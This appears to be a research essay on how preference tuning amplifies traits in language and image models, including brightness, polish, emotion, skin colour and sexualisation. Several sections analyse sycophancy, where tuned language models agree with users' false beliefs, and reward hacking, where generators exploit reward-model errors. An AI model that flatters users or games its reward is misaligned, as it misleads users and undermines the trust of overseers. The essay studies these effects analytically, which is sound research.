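$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every model. The second subtracts a distance that is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so no other model can do better than $\pi^*$.

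Now suppose that the starting model is a base model, that 20% of its outputs are dramatic and the rest are calm, and that raters prefer a dramatic output to a calm one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, dramatic outputs then earn about 0.2 more reward. Tuning multiplies the odds of a dramatic output by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which is the same as

$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

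Tuning therefore multiplies the starting odds by the raters' odds, 1.22, raised to the power 1/β. A dramatic share of 20% gives starting odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. When β is 0.1, the power is 10, so tuning multiplies the starting odds by about 7.4. This gives odds of 1.86, or a dramatic share of 65%. When β is 0.05, the power is 20, so tuning multiplies the starting odds by about 55, and the share becomes 93%.

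| β | Multiplier on the odds | Dramatic share if raters prefer drama 55% of the time | Dramatic share if raters prefer calm 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% | 0.5% |

The last column repeats the arithmetic for raters who prefer calm, so tuning divides the odds by the multiplier and drama almost disappears. Amplification alone is therefore no evidence for the intensity view, because it can make a model more or less dramatic depending on which raters favour.

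At β = 0.05, tuning raises the share of dramatic outputs from 20% to 93%, but people would prefer the tuned model's output to the old model's only about 54% of the time. If the 45% of choices that favour calm outputs always come from the same people, nearly half the users now almost always get the kind of output they like less.

These figures are not forecasts for a real model, because β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, which developers can change, and because real training only approximates the ideal solution. The example also gives every dramatic output the same bonus, whereas real outputs vary in quality. This variation doesn't change the formula as long as it is the same among dramatic and calm outputs, because it then cancels out.

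The same reasoning works for any measurable feature $g$, such as brightness or the number of exclamation marks. Tuning changes its average by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z} \approx \frac{\text{Cov}(g, r)}{\beta}$$

where the covariance is over the starting model's outputs and the approximation holds when β is large. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the feature tend to get higher rewards, so at first the feature moves in whichever direction the reward leans. In the example the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.032. At β = 1 the approximation gives a rise of 3.2 percentage points, and the true rise is 3.4. At β = 0.1 it gives 32 points and the true rise is 45, so it is too rough for heavy tuning.

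### What sycophancy research adds

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proved the exact covariance formula and used it to explain why tuning can make language models agree with users who are wrong. For a given prompt, let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers that agree with the user's false belief, and $m_0$ the average over answers that don't. Tuning makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$.

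With light tuning, this depends on whether agreeing answers get the higher average reward. With heavy tuning it may not, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the few outputs with the highest rewards. The same could happen with drama. Suppose rewards for dramatic outputs average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, while rewards for calm ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and both are normally distributed. Raters then slightly prefer calm outputs on average. Lighter tuning, at β = 0.5, lowers the dramatic share from 20% to 18%, but heavier tuning, at β = 0.1, raises it to 53%. At β = 0.1, the best dramatic outputs get enough weight to more than offset the bad ones, so predicting the change from average ratings would give the wrong direction.

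Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N). As the number of answers grew, the model became more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

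Best-of-N sampling can quickly amplify a slight preference, since only the order of the scores matters. If a reward model scores every dramatic output even slightly above every calm one, a calm output is chosen only when all the candidates are calm. If 20% of candidates are dramatic, the share of chosen outputs that are dramatic is 59% with four candidates and 97% with sixteen. This share would rise more slowly if the scores also reflected differences in quality.

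Shapira and colleagues also worked out the smallest correction that stops tuning from making a model more sycophantic than it was. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

This penalty produces the model closest to the ordinary tuned model among all those that are no more sycophantic than the starting model. Where the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and the penalty has no effect. In the 55% example, λ is 0.2, which equals the bonus for dramatic outputs, so their share stays at 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved this result but didn't train a model with the penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who made models less sycophantic under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

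The theorem applies to style unchanged, but the penalty is harder to transfer. "No more than before" is a sensible limit on agreeing with falsehoods, which is a fault, but users often want drama, and there is no reason to treat the starting model's share of it as the right amount. If the web has too many blazing sunsets, the penalty would preserve the excess. It would also need to switch off when a prompt asks for drama, much as Mannering and colleagues want attractiveness to count only on request. The penalty also depends on a detector, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector of agreement risks exploiting its mistakes. A detector of excessive drama would probably be worse, because people agree less about what it should detect.

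### Features that ride along

A feature can also spread without any rater liking it, if it tends to appear alongside something that earns reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In this equation, the change in a feature's average at each training step equals the covariance between the feature and how much that step raised or lowered each output's probability. This holds whether the feature earned the reward or only appeared alongside something that did.

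Researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint about the answer. They varied how often the hints were right and rewarded only correct answers, regardless of whether the model followed the hint. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect. The measured change matched the sum of the covariances to within 0.033.

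Something similar could happen with pictures. If raters like fine detail, and detailed pictures also tend to have strong contrast, a generator may learn both, and nobody could tell from its output that raters were indifferent to the contrast. It is therefore risky to infer from a dramatic model that raters like drama. Soubki and colleagues point out that the equation isn't a forecast, because it requires the model's probabilities after each step as well as before. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has a similar aim and introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can deal with the cause.

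### Over-optimisation

In the 55% example, the reward model was exactly right, because people preferred the dramatic output 55% of the time and still would after tuning. Over-optimisation is a different problem, in which the reward model is wrong and the generator exploits its errors.

Leo Gao and colleagues gave the standard demonstration by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training a generator on a less accurate one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, report that the generator's score on the less accurate model kept rising after its score on the large one had begun to fall. They add that Rafailov and colleagues found related problems in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. The plain faces that turned beautiful look like a case of this, since HPSv2.1's score rose while the pictures stopped matching the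 prompt. Jargon is a simpler case because the reward models scored it highly and people didn't like it, so tuning could make the text worse from the first step.

Either amplification of a real taste or over-optimisation could produce a model with 93% dramatic outputs. To find out which happened, a developer could show people new pairs of outputs, one from before tuning and one from after. If people still slightly prefer the tuned model's outputs, tuning has amplified a real taste, but if they prefer the old model's, the developer has over-optimised. A more accurate reward model would help with over-optimisation but would leave the amplification in place, while a larger β limits both.

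### The question and the rater's state

Tuning can turn a few percentage points into a large shift, so even small influences on raters can matter. The face study found that the wording of the question is one such influence. Participants who took longer in that study also tended to show less bias towards attractive faces, but this could have been chance.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people judge without changing what they want. Participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game. Showing them calculations about each route, or training them to follow a rule, changed their choices a good deal. Changing only the question had a significant effect in some settings and not in others. The training no longer worked when participants had to apply their rule to a new task, perhaps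 because they were too tired. This gives some reason to doubt that a briefing would keep guiding raters through a long shift of varied work, though driving games are very different from pictures and prose.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that people who label data under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. If so, stressful working conditions could unintentionally make a model more emotional. Collecting thousands of labels wouldn't remove this bias, because it would shift ratings in the same direction, whereas ordinary mistakes tend to cancel out.

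They illustrate this with invented numbers. If strained raters make 20% of the judgements, and strain shifts their preference by 15 percentage points, the overall preference shifts by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. That adds about 0.12 to the reward gap, which at β = 0.1 would more than triple the odds of the validating answer. But they have no data from raters, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mostly from content moderation, where workers look at violent and abusive material. They suggest testing the idea by checking whether the extra validation appears mainly in answers to people who are distressed, lonely or grieving, as it should if strain is the cause. If a model is just as effusive in answers about spreadsheets, the cause is probably something else.

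## Image models before and after preference training

Few published studies compare the same image model before and after preference training, because companies don't always release the earlier version. Several come close, and they give good evidence that tuning on popular reward models makes pictures more polished. There is weaker evidence that it makes them more cheerful. Pictures can become more or less colourful, and very few studies have measured emotional intensity.

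### Asking for ugly pictures

To measure polish, Guo and colleagues asked for unpolished pictures. They took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each caption, they randomly picked two to four of twelve qualities, including lighting, colour and detail, and found the descriptions of a bad picture on those qualities in another reward model's rating guidelines. A language model then worked the descriptions into the caption. For example, a plain request for a fire hydrant became a request for a dark picture of a hydrant with warped shapes.

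Each generator made one picture from the original caption and another from the unconventional prompt, and HPSv3 scored both against the original caption. HPSv3 gives much higher scores to conventionally attractive pictures, so it is a useful measure of polish. A generator that follows the unconventional prompt and makes an ugly picture should get a much lower score for it. The table gives the average scores (those for the original captions are calculated from the drops that Guo and colleagues report).

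| Model | Tuning | Ordinary caption | Unconventional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting version | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Tuned to follow instructions | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Flux Dev | Starting version | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | Flux Dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| SDXL | Starting version | 8.5 | 4.4 |
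| Playground 2.5 | A relative of SDXL, tuned for looks | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Nano Banana | A closed model from Google | 12.1 | 2.7 |

The Stable Diffusion 3.5 rows are the most informative because both tuned versions started from the same model and used the same reinforcement learning method, Flow-GRPO. Rewarding the model for following instructions left its polish almost unchanged, but rewarding it with PickScore added about four points of polish to pictures that were supposed to be ugly. So the added polish came from the preference reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

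DanceFlux is the most extreme case. When asked for ugly pictures, it produced ones that scored 12.8 on average, higher than the 12.2 for Flux Dev's ordinary pictures. Guo and colleagues warn that Flux Dev had probably already been through some preference training, so this comparison probably shows the effect of adding more.

Playground's score, by contrast, fell about as far as SDXL's (4.2 points against 4.0) but from a higher starting point. It seems to respond to the request about as much as SDXL does, but all its images are more polished. Nano Banana's ordinary images are as polished as Flux Dev's, yet its ugly ones are by far the ugliest, so a model can make good-looking images by default and still follow an explicit request for ugly ones.

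Guo and colleagues also had a large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, judge which of each generator's two pictures better fitted the unconventional prompt. For DanceFlux, the picture meant to be ugly fitted better only about 36% of the time, and the ordinary picture did as well or better in the other cases. DanceFlux and Playground did significantly worse than their starting versions, but Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore did not (p = 0.57).

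Despite this exception, PickScore may still add polish. The test compares a generator's two pictures only with each other, and even a small advantage counts as a success. If tuning makes both pictures glossier, the less glossy one can still win. A user who asked for a murky photograph would then get one murkier than the default but much cleaner than the untuned model would have made.

Using an AI judge is a weakness, but not a serious one. Guo and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL's ratings with people's and found strong agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The HPSv3 scores, which don't depend on the judge, show the same increase in polish.

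### Reward models and unconventional pictures

Guo and colleagues used the same pairs of pictures to test the reward models. They gave each model the unconventional prompt and both pictures, and counted how often it gave the higher score to the picture that Qwen3-VL had chosen as the better match. HPSv3 did so 38% of the time, HPSv2.1 57%, MPS 71%, ImageReward 76% and PickScore 85%. CLIP and BLIP, which measure how well a picture fits a caption, reached 91% and 97%.

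CLIP and BLIP, on which several of these reward models were built, handled the prompts well enough, so fitting them to human choices seems to have made them worse at this task. The ranking also matches how the generators behaved. DanceFlux, trained partly on HPSv2.1, often did not respond to the request, whereas the model trained on PickScore still did. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only two generators, and they belong to different families.

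The accuracies are also flawed. For most of the models, they are consistent with the published F1 scores (a second measure of accuracy) only if the unconventional picture was the right answer in nearly every pair. A model that simply gave high scores to murky pictures would therefore have come top. BLIP didn't do this on every kind of picture. In a separate check on about 10,000 paintings, its average score was 0.996 when each painting had its own caption and 0.086 when the captions were shuffled.

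HPSv3 also gives low scores to deliberately unconventional pictures. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with effects such as blur or grain from a dataset drawn from photography sites. An AI model wrote two captions for each photograph, one describing the subject and the effect and one describing only the subject. An image generator then made a clean picture from the subject-only caption. When the researchers gave HPSv3 both pictures with the caption that included the effect, it scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. For photographs that imitated damaged film, the gap was 13.2 points.

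The paintings averaged 5.86, which would put them tenth out of twelve on HPSv3's public leaderboard of image generators. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. HPSv3's developers trained it to compare generated pictures and photographs, so limited training on paintings may explain some of the low scores, though it explains the photographs' scores less well.

### Happy, sad, angry and frightened faces

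Guo and colleagues tested valence with more closely matched pictures. They had Nano Banana generate a happy image, then edit it to make the person sad, angry or frightened while changing as little else as possible. Each reward model scored the happy picture and an edited one against a prompt that named the negative emotion. The table shows how often each model correctly scored the edited picture higher.

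| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time. In an example on Guo and colleagues' conference poster, one face scored 14.6 when happy, 12.8 when sad, 11.4 when angry and 10.6 when frightened.

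The happy picture was always the original and the negative ones were always edits, so any damage from editing would have counted against the negative emotions. HPSv3 could penalize anger more heavily or be better at detecting the damage. Starting from a neutral face and editing it into all four emotions would have avoided this problem.

They then tested whether generators could still depict negative emotions. They wrote 30 emotionally neutral prompts, each with a blank for an emotion word, and filled each blank with four different words in turn, making 120 prompts. They cropped each picture to the face and used BLIP to score how well it matched a caption such as "The face shows angry expression".

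| Model | Happy | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| PrefFlux | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Flux Krea | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Nano Banana | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

DanceFlux did better than Flux Dev on happiness and much worse on the other three emotions. Flux Krea, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Nano Banana all scored within 0.01 of it on happiness, but its scores on the other three were unusually low. Guo and colleagues say that when an otherwise neutral prompt mentioned a negative emotion only once, DanceFlux usually produced a neutral or even positive face. Mehta and Buntain found the opposite in earlier generators, which leaned towards negative emotion.

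Each number in the table averages only 30 prompts and comes without a margin of error. A fall from 0.51 to 0.27 is probably real, but the smaller differences may not be. BLIP was also poor at recognising fear in the edited faces, so the fear column is the least reliable.

The two experiments together don't show that reward models mark down anger and that training on them therefore removes it. HPSv3 did worst on the edited faces, but DanceFlux's developers used HPSv2.1 and CLIP. HPSv2, the version in the face test, scored the angry face higher 70% of the time when the prompt asked for anger. Training on that reward with angry prompts should, if anything, have made the faces angrier.

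These results could be consistent if few training prompts name an emotion and smiling faces score higher when the prompt doesn't mention one. The generator could then learn to make people smile in general and keep doing so when a prompt asks for anger. Scoring the edited faces again with HPSv2.1, using prompts that don't mention emotion, would test this. Guo and colleagues didn't report such a test, so the link between the reward and the missing anger remains a plausible guess.

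PrefFlux, another tuned version of Flux, scored about the same as Flux Dev for sadness and anger, and higher for fear. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a reward for following complex instructions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), who developed the method behind PrefFlux, describe the training differently in *Pref-GRPO*. They had a preference model compare pictures two at a time, and they used the complex instructions as a test. If they are right, PrefFlux kept its range of emotions through preference training, which is a counterexample to the idea that such training always suppresses negative emotion.

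DanceFlux can also soften a picture's message. Guo and colleagues' poster compares its pictures with Flux Krea's for prompts such as a kneeling soldier under a blood-red sky or a masked child beside a polluted river. DanceFlux turned the criticism into something polished, and HPSv3 scored its version higher in all 20 pairs. However, Flux Krea isn't DanceFlux's starting model, so other differences between the two could have contributed.

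### Brighter or dimmer, depending on the reward

Whether preference training raises or lowers salience depends on the reward model. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. They had two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, produce 16 versions of each missing part. A reward model scored the versions, and the best and worst became the winner and loser for DPO. They repeated this with nine reward models, keeping the other training settings the same, to see how each reward model affected the pictures.

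Tuning with HPSv2 led to bright light, vivid colours and complicated, detailed scenes, while tuning with PickScore led to dim light, muted colours and simple scenes. The effect on quality depended on the starting model. HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant pictures garish but improved FLUX.1 Fill's plain ones.

Shen and colleagues judged the colours by looking at sample pictures and did not measure them. Their scores are still weak evidence of the conflict between the two rewards. On one benchmark, tuning BrushNet with PickScore lowered its average HPSv2 score from 27.5 to 27.3, but tuning FLUX.1 Fill the same way barely changed its HPSv2 score.

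They also tried combining the reward models, ranking the candidates by their average position across them. This produced pictures with more balanced colours. GPT-4, used as an outside judge, placed the combination second in three of four tests and first in none. The combination's main advantage is that a developer doesn't have to know in advance whether a generator needs brightening or dimming. It also worked better with more training data. As the data grew, models tuned with HPSv2 kept scoring higher on the other reward models, but GPT-4 rated them lower, a sign of over-optimisation.

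Other researchers report bright colours after tuning with HPSv2 or its successors. *Pref-GRPO* found that training on HPSv2 led to oversaturated pictures, and that training on UnifiedReward, a different reward model, led to unnaturally dark ones while the UnifiedReward score kept rising. *E-GRPO* (2026) added CLIP to the reward because training on HPSv2.1 alone could cause oversaturation. PickScore has the opposite reputation. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which trains a generator to produce a range of colours, multiplies each colour's reward by PickScore partly to discourage oversaturation.

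Ruling out reinforcement learning itself as the cause requires a model trained the same way on a reward unrelated to taste. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a small image model, separately on the human preference score HPSv2, on an object detector that checks for the requested items, and on a model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt. Training on HPSv2 produced striking colours and vibrant backgrounds, often unrealistically so. The other two rewards produced simpler scenes centred on the object. Combining HPSv2 with the object detector didn't eliminate the saturation.

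After training with each of the three rewards, Janus-Pro also still made pictures with faults such as duplicated limbs or bent tennis rackets. To see why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one picture had visible faults and the other didn't. HPSv2 scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, barely more than half. When a reward model is this poor at telling clean pictures from faulty ones, a generator can raise its score more easily with brighter colours than with better anatomy.

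### The same ratings can lead to different colours

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, found a result that doesn't fit the simplest explanation for the bright pictures, which is that raters like bright pictures. They trained a new reward model on the same mixture of human choices as HPSv3, but built it from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whereas HPSv3 was built from a vision-language model. They then tuned copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with each reward model, using the same settings.

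Even at its best checkpoint, before over-optimisation became severe, the model tuned with HPSv3 had drifted further towards excessive brightness, saturation and contrast than the model tuned with the new reward model. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judges, rated the second model's pictures as more realistic at all 18 checkpoints. When training went on too long, HPSv3 led to implausible colours and shapes, and the new reward model could lead to muted colours and faces where there shouldn't be any.

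Both reward models learned from the same human choices, so the difference must come from how each model generalised from them. This weakens, but doesn't refute, the argument that AI pictures are garish because people vote for garish pictures. Both models could have learned a real preference for brightness and differed only in how far they exaggerated it.

The training algorithm also matters. GRPO, the family of methods behind DanceFlux and PrefFlux, generates a group of pictures for one prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues point out that this division can exaggerate trivial differences. For example, if four nearly identical pictures score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283, their scores become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same values that scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give. If the top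 picture scored highest because it was very slightly brighter, training pushes the generator strongly towards brightness.

Wang and colleagues replace each picture's score with its win rate in pairwise comparisons, and report that this greatly reduces oversaturation and darkening. The arithmetic alone doesn't explain the improvement, because GRPO divides the win rates by their standard deviation too. If the brightest of the four pictures won every comparison, the second brightest won all but one, and so on, the final numbers would be the same as before. The improvement may come from a judge with less colour bias, or one whose errors are less consistent.

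*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compared two training algorithms after matching their rewards as closely as possible. Images from one of them, Flow-GRPO, clearly drifted in style on every prompt the researchers tried. They suggest that its noisier updates cause random changes in the model that the reward didn't encourage. Some of the "AI look" after tuning could therefore be a side effect of the training algorithm rather than a result of human preferences.

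### Repairing pictures and beautifying them

Preference training can make pictures brighter. It can also correct mangled hands, which a model may produce even though the hands in its training photographs were fine. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*. They trained a classifier to tell real images from the model's own and used its output as the reward, so the model learned to produce images more like its training data without human ratings.

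This alone raised the models' scores on human-preference rewards, so raters appear to want, in part, a more faithful copy of the data. Beltran-Velez and colleagues then added ordinary preference training. This gave a better trade-off between reward and faithfulness than preference training on the original model, with less oversaturation and excessive brightness. That may be because training on a preference reward makes images brighter whether a model draws hands well or badly, but a model that already draws them well needs less of that training to reach the same score.

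### Do reward models like detail?

If people are drawn to busy pictures, reward models should score them highly. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that older reward models do the opposite. They trace the problem to these models' origins in CLIP, whose score they describe roughly as

$$\text{CLIP score} \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\, I(v)}}$$

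where $I(t)$ is the information in the prompt, $I(v)$ the information in the picture, and $I(v;t)$ the information they share. Somebody who types "a cat" might get a cat on a plain background or a cat in a cluttered Victorian study. The study adds to $I(v)$ but not to $I(v;t)$. If it doubles the information in the picture, the score falls by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 29%.

Ba and colleagues' own results suggest that the problem is milder in models trained on human choices. They used language models to add description to short prompts, generated pictures from the longer prompts, and compared these with pictures that people had chosen in the Pick-a-Pic data. CLIP scored the detailed picture higher in only 53% of pairs, compared with 58% for ImageReward, 72% for HPSv2 and 75% for PickScore. HPSv2 and PickScore were both built from CLIP, so training on human choices seems to have made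 them favor detail, or at least something that came with it.

The detailed pictures were probably better in other ways too, because they came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a much newer model than most of those behind the Pick-a-Pic data. Ba and colleagues also assumed that the detailed picture in every pair was the better one, instead of asking people to judge each pair.

Comparing results within one generator avoids the difference in age. With the longer prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's average PickScore fell from 22.03 to 22.01 and its ImageReward score from 0.96 to 0.91. So detail that the user didn't ask for lowered both scores, but the drop in PickScore was tiny compared with the 0.69 points that tuning on PickScore added.

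The findings about tuning are even harder to reconcile. Shen and colleagues saw that tuning with HPSv2 filled pictures with detail, while tuning with PickScore left them sparse. Ba and colleagues tuned a different generator by a different method and saw that HPSv2 improved the colours but added little detail, while PickScore added detail but distorted the colours. Both observations come from sample pictures. Either result could depend on the generator, and neither justifies a general claim about which reward makes pictures busier.

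Ba and colleagues did measure detail when they tuned an image model with their own reward model, which they had trained to give detailed pictures higher scores. They used compressed file size as the measure, since a busy picture takes up more space than a plain one. After tuning, the average size rose by about 7%, from 313 to 335. Ten annotators preferred the tuned model's picture to the original's in 71% of comparisons over 300 prompts. But the tuned model also scored better on an aesthetic measure, so the annotators may have been responding to that rather than to the added detail.

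### Whose face appears

A standard of beauty can also change which people appear in an image. Mannering and colleagues had already noticed that tuning for higher reward made faces younger and often whiter. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They used prompts that don't mention race or sex, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", and searched for starting noise that made the generator produce, for example, an Asian woman. They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the reward.

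With HPS as the reward, 89.2% of the people who weren't white at the start ended up looking white, according to an automatic classifier. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. People who started out white almost always stayed white. Using ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men.

The classifier uses CLIP to measure how similar each picture is to photographs of people who reported their own race and sex, so it may share some of CLIP's errors. The large gap between HPS and CLIP is therefore more informative than either figure alone. CLIP had no preference training but still had a noticeable effect, which suggests that part of the bias came from the web and human choices added more.

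Abdel Magid and colleagues changed only the noise, not the generator's parameters. Their results show which way a reward model pushes, but not how far a tuned model would go, especially if its developer had penalised it for moving away from its starting point. But the whiter faces that Mannering and colleagues saw came from actual tuning, so the effect probably isn't limited to noise adjustment.

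The reward models HPS and ImageReward generally ranked white faces highest, even when the prompt was an unflattering word such as "dishonest". For prompts that named a job, the scores followed American employment figures, with men scoring higher for jobs that mostly men do. The scores seem to favour typical people more than attractive ones. This supports the idea that reward models favour the familiar, and suggests that "polish" is a slightly too favourable term for what they reward.

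Raising the PickScore, by contrast, increased the share of sexualised pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, which complicates its reputation for restraint. A study that measured only brightness and saturation would miss this effect, because a picture with dim light and muted colours can still catch attention through its subject.

### Emotional intensity

None of these comparisons measured emotional intensity separately from valence, for example by asking people to rate how strong the emotion was in pictures from before and after preference training. BLIP's scores for faces come closest, but they measure how recognisable a particular emotion is. DanceFlux's low score for anger could mean that people meant to look angry are only mildly irritated, or that they are grinning. Mild irritation would be a fall in intensity, but grinning would be a change in valence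 that might leave intensity as high as before.

Colour is a poor measure of emotional intensity, although the two are related. In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025), 56 participants rated pictures before and after editing, and turning the pictures grey moderately lowered their arousal ratings (d = 0.68). More vivid colours might therefore add some intensity to a scene. But DanceFlux, whose pictures Guo and colleagues describe on their poster as hyper-saturated, is also the model that is worst at showing anger, fear or sadness.

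The missing measurement wouldn't be hard to make, because existing measures of emotion would work on pictures from a model before and after tuning. *MooD* (2026), which describes a method for editing the emotion in a picture, had 33 participants rate valence and arousal on separate nine-point scales. *EPIG* (2026) used an automatic arousal score, which compares a picture with two descriptions, one of a calm, sleepy scene and one of an intense, exciting scene. Both papers tested whether a generator could match a target emotion.

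Until somebody does that, the best clue is which emotions people associate with beauty. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), people and AI models judged 347 images. For both, beauty correlated with joy, admiration and satisfaction, which supports the pleasantness view. Awe and entrancement, two of the more overwhelming emotions, correlated strongly with beauty in all six sets of AI judgements, but not significantly in people's. A developer who replaced human raters with AI judges might therefore end up with pictures that are more awe-inspiring but not more beautiful to people.

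## Other causes of the dramatic look

The training history on Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* page includes no preference training for the first version, released in 2022, so that model's pictures should show roughly what a generator makes before raters have judged its output. Mehta and Buntain studied 10,000 of these pictures and found that many were frightening even when the prompt wasn't.

### Fear in Stable Diffusion's pictures

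In *DiffusionDB*, Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) collected 14 million pictures that people had made by typing prompts to a bot on Stable Diffusion's public chat server. Mehta and Buntain took 10,000 of these with their prompts. They trained a classifier to name the emotion a picture evokes, using EmoSet, a collection of 118,102 images that each have one of eight emotion labels. For the prompts they used an existing text classifier that recognises 27 emotions. They then merged both sets of labels into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and calculated two rates for each:

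- **True-positive rate:** of the prompts that contain the emotion, the share whose pictures also evoke it.
- **False-positive rate:** of the prompts that don't contain the emotion, the share whose pictures evoke it anyway.

A generator that leans towards fear should have high values on both measures for fear. Fear had the highest values, at about 60% and nearly 40%, and joy came second on both. The other four emotions had false-positive rates below 10%.

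The false-positive rate of nearly 40% is the share of prompts without fear that lead to frightening pictures. Mehta and Buntain misread it as the chance that a frightening picture came from a prompt without fear. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 prompts in 1,000 are fearful. At these rates, they would lead to 30 frightening pictures, and the other 950 prompts would lead to 380. About 93% of the frightening pictures would then come from prompts without fear, so the excess looks even bigger when the rate is read correctly.

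The image classifier probably accounts for some of the excess. Mehta and Buntain checked 200 of its labels and accepted 86%, compared with 96% of EmoSet's original labels. On Emotion6, a separate set of photographs that people had labelled, the classifier's false-positive rate was below 20% for every emotion, but the rate for fear was among the three highest. Fear isn't its default label, though, since it tended to label images of random noise as joyful.

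The prompts are a bigger problem because they can imply an emotion without naming it. A text classifier could easily find no fear in "a ruined castle at night, fog, atmospheric lighting", but whoever typed it probably wanted something eerie. An eerie picture would then count as a false positive even though the generator did what the user asked. Prompts like this are probably common in the data, since popular phrases in DiffusionDB include "atmospheric lighting" and the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator.

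The labels don't match well either. The image classifier must choose exactly one emotion and has no neutral option, so it assigns an emotion even to a dull picture. The text classifier can find several emotions in a prompt or almost none. For "surprise", Mehta and Buntain had to match awe in pictures with curiosity, confusion and realisation in prompts. Even after they merged the labels, the highest correlation between prompt and picture for any of the six emotions was only 0.06, for fear. The labels also don't record how strong an emotion is, so an excess of fear labels doesn't show that the pictures are emotionally intense.

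Mehta and Buntain later sent 3,000 of the prompts to GPT-Image-1.5, a much newer OpenAI model. Nearly half failed, leaving 1,642 pictures. Most of the failures seemed to occur because OpenAI's moderation rules blocked prompts that named real people. They then ran the prompts that had worked through SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. In both models, fear again had the highest true- and false-positive rates, followed by joy. Mehta and Buntain take this as a sign that the bias is widespread, but all three tests used the same classifiers and prompts from the same collection. If those prompts imply eerie pictures, any competent generator will seem biased towards fear. Prompts for ordinary scenes, such as a bus stop or a kitchen, would be a better test.

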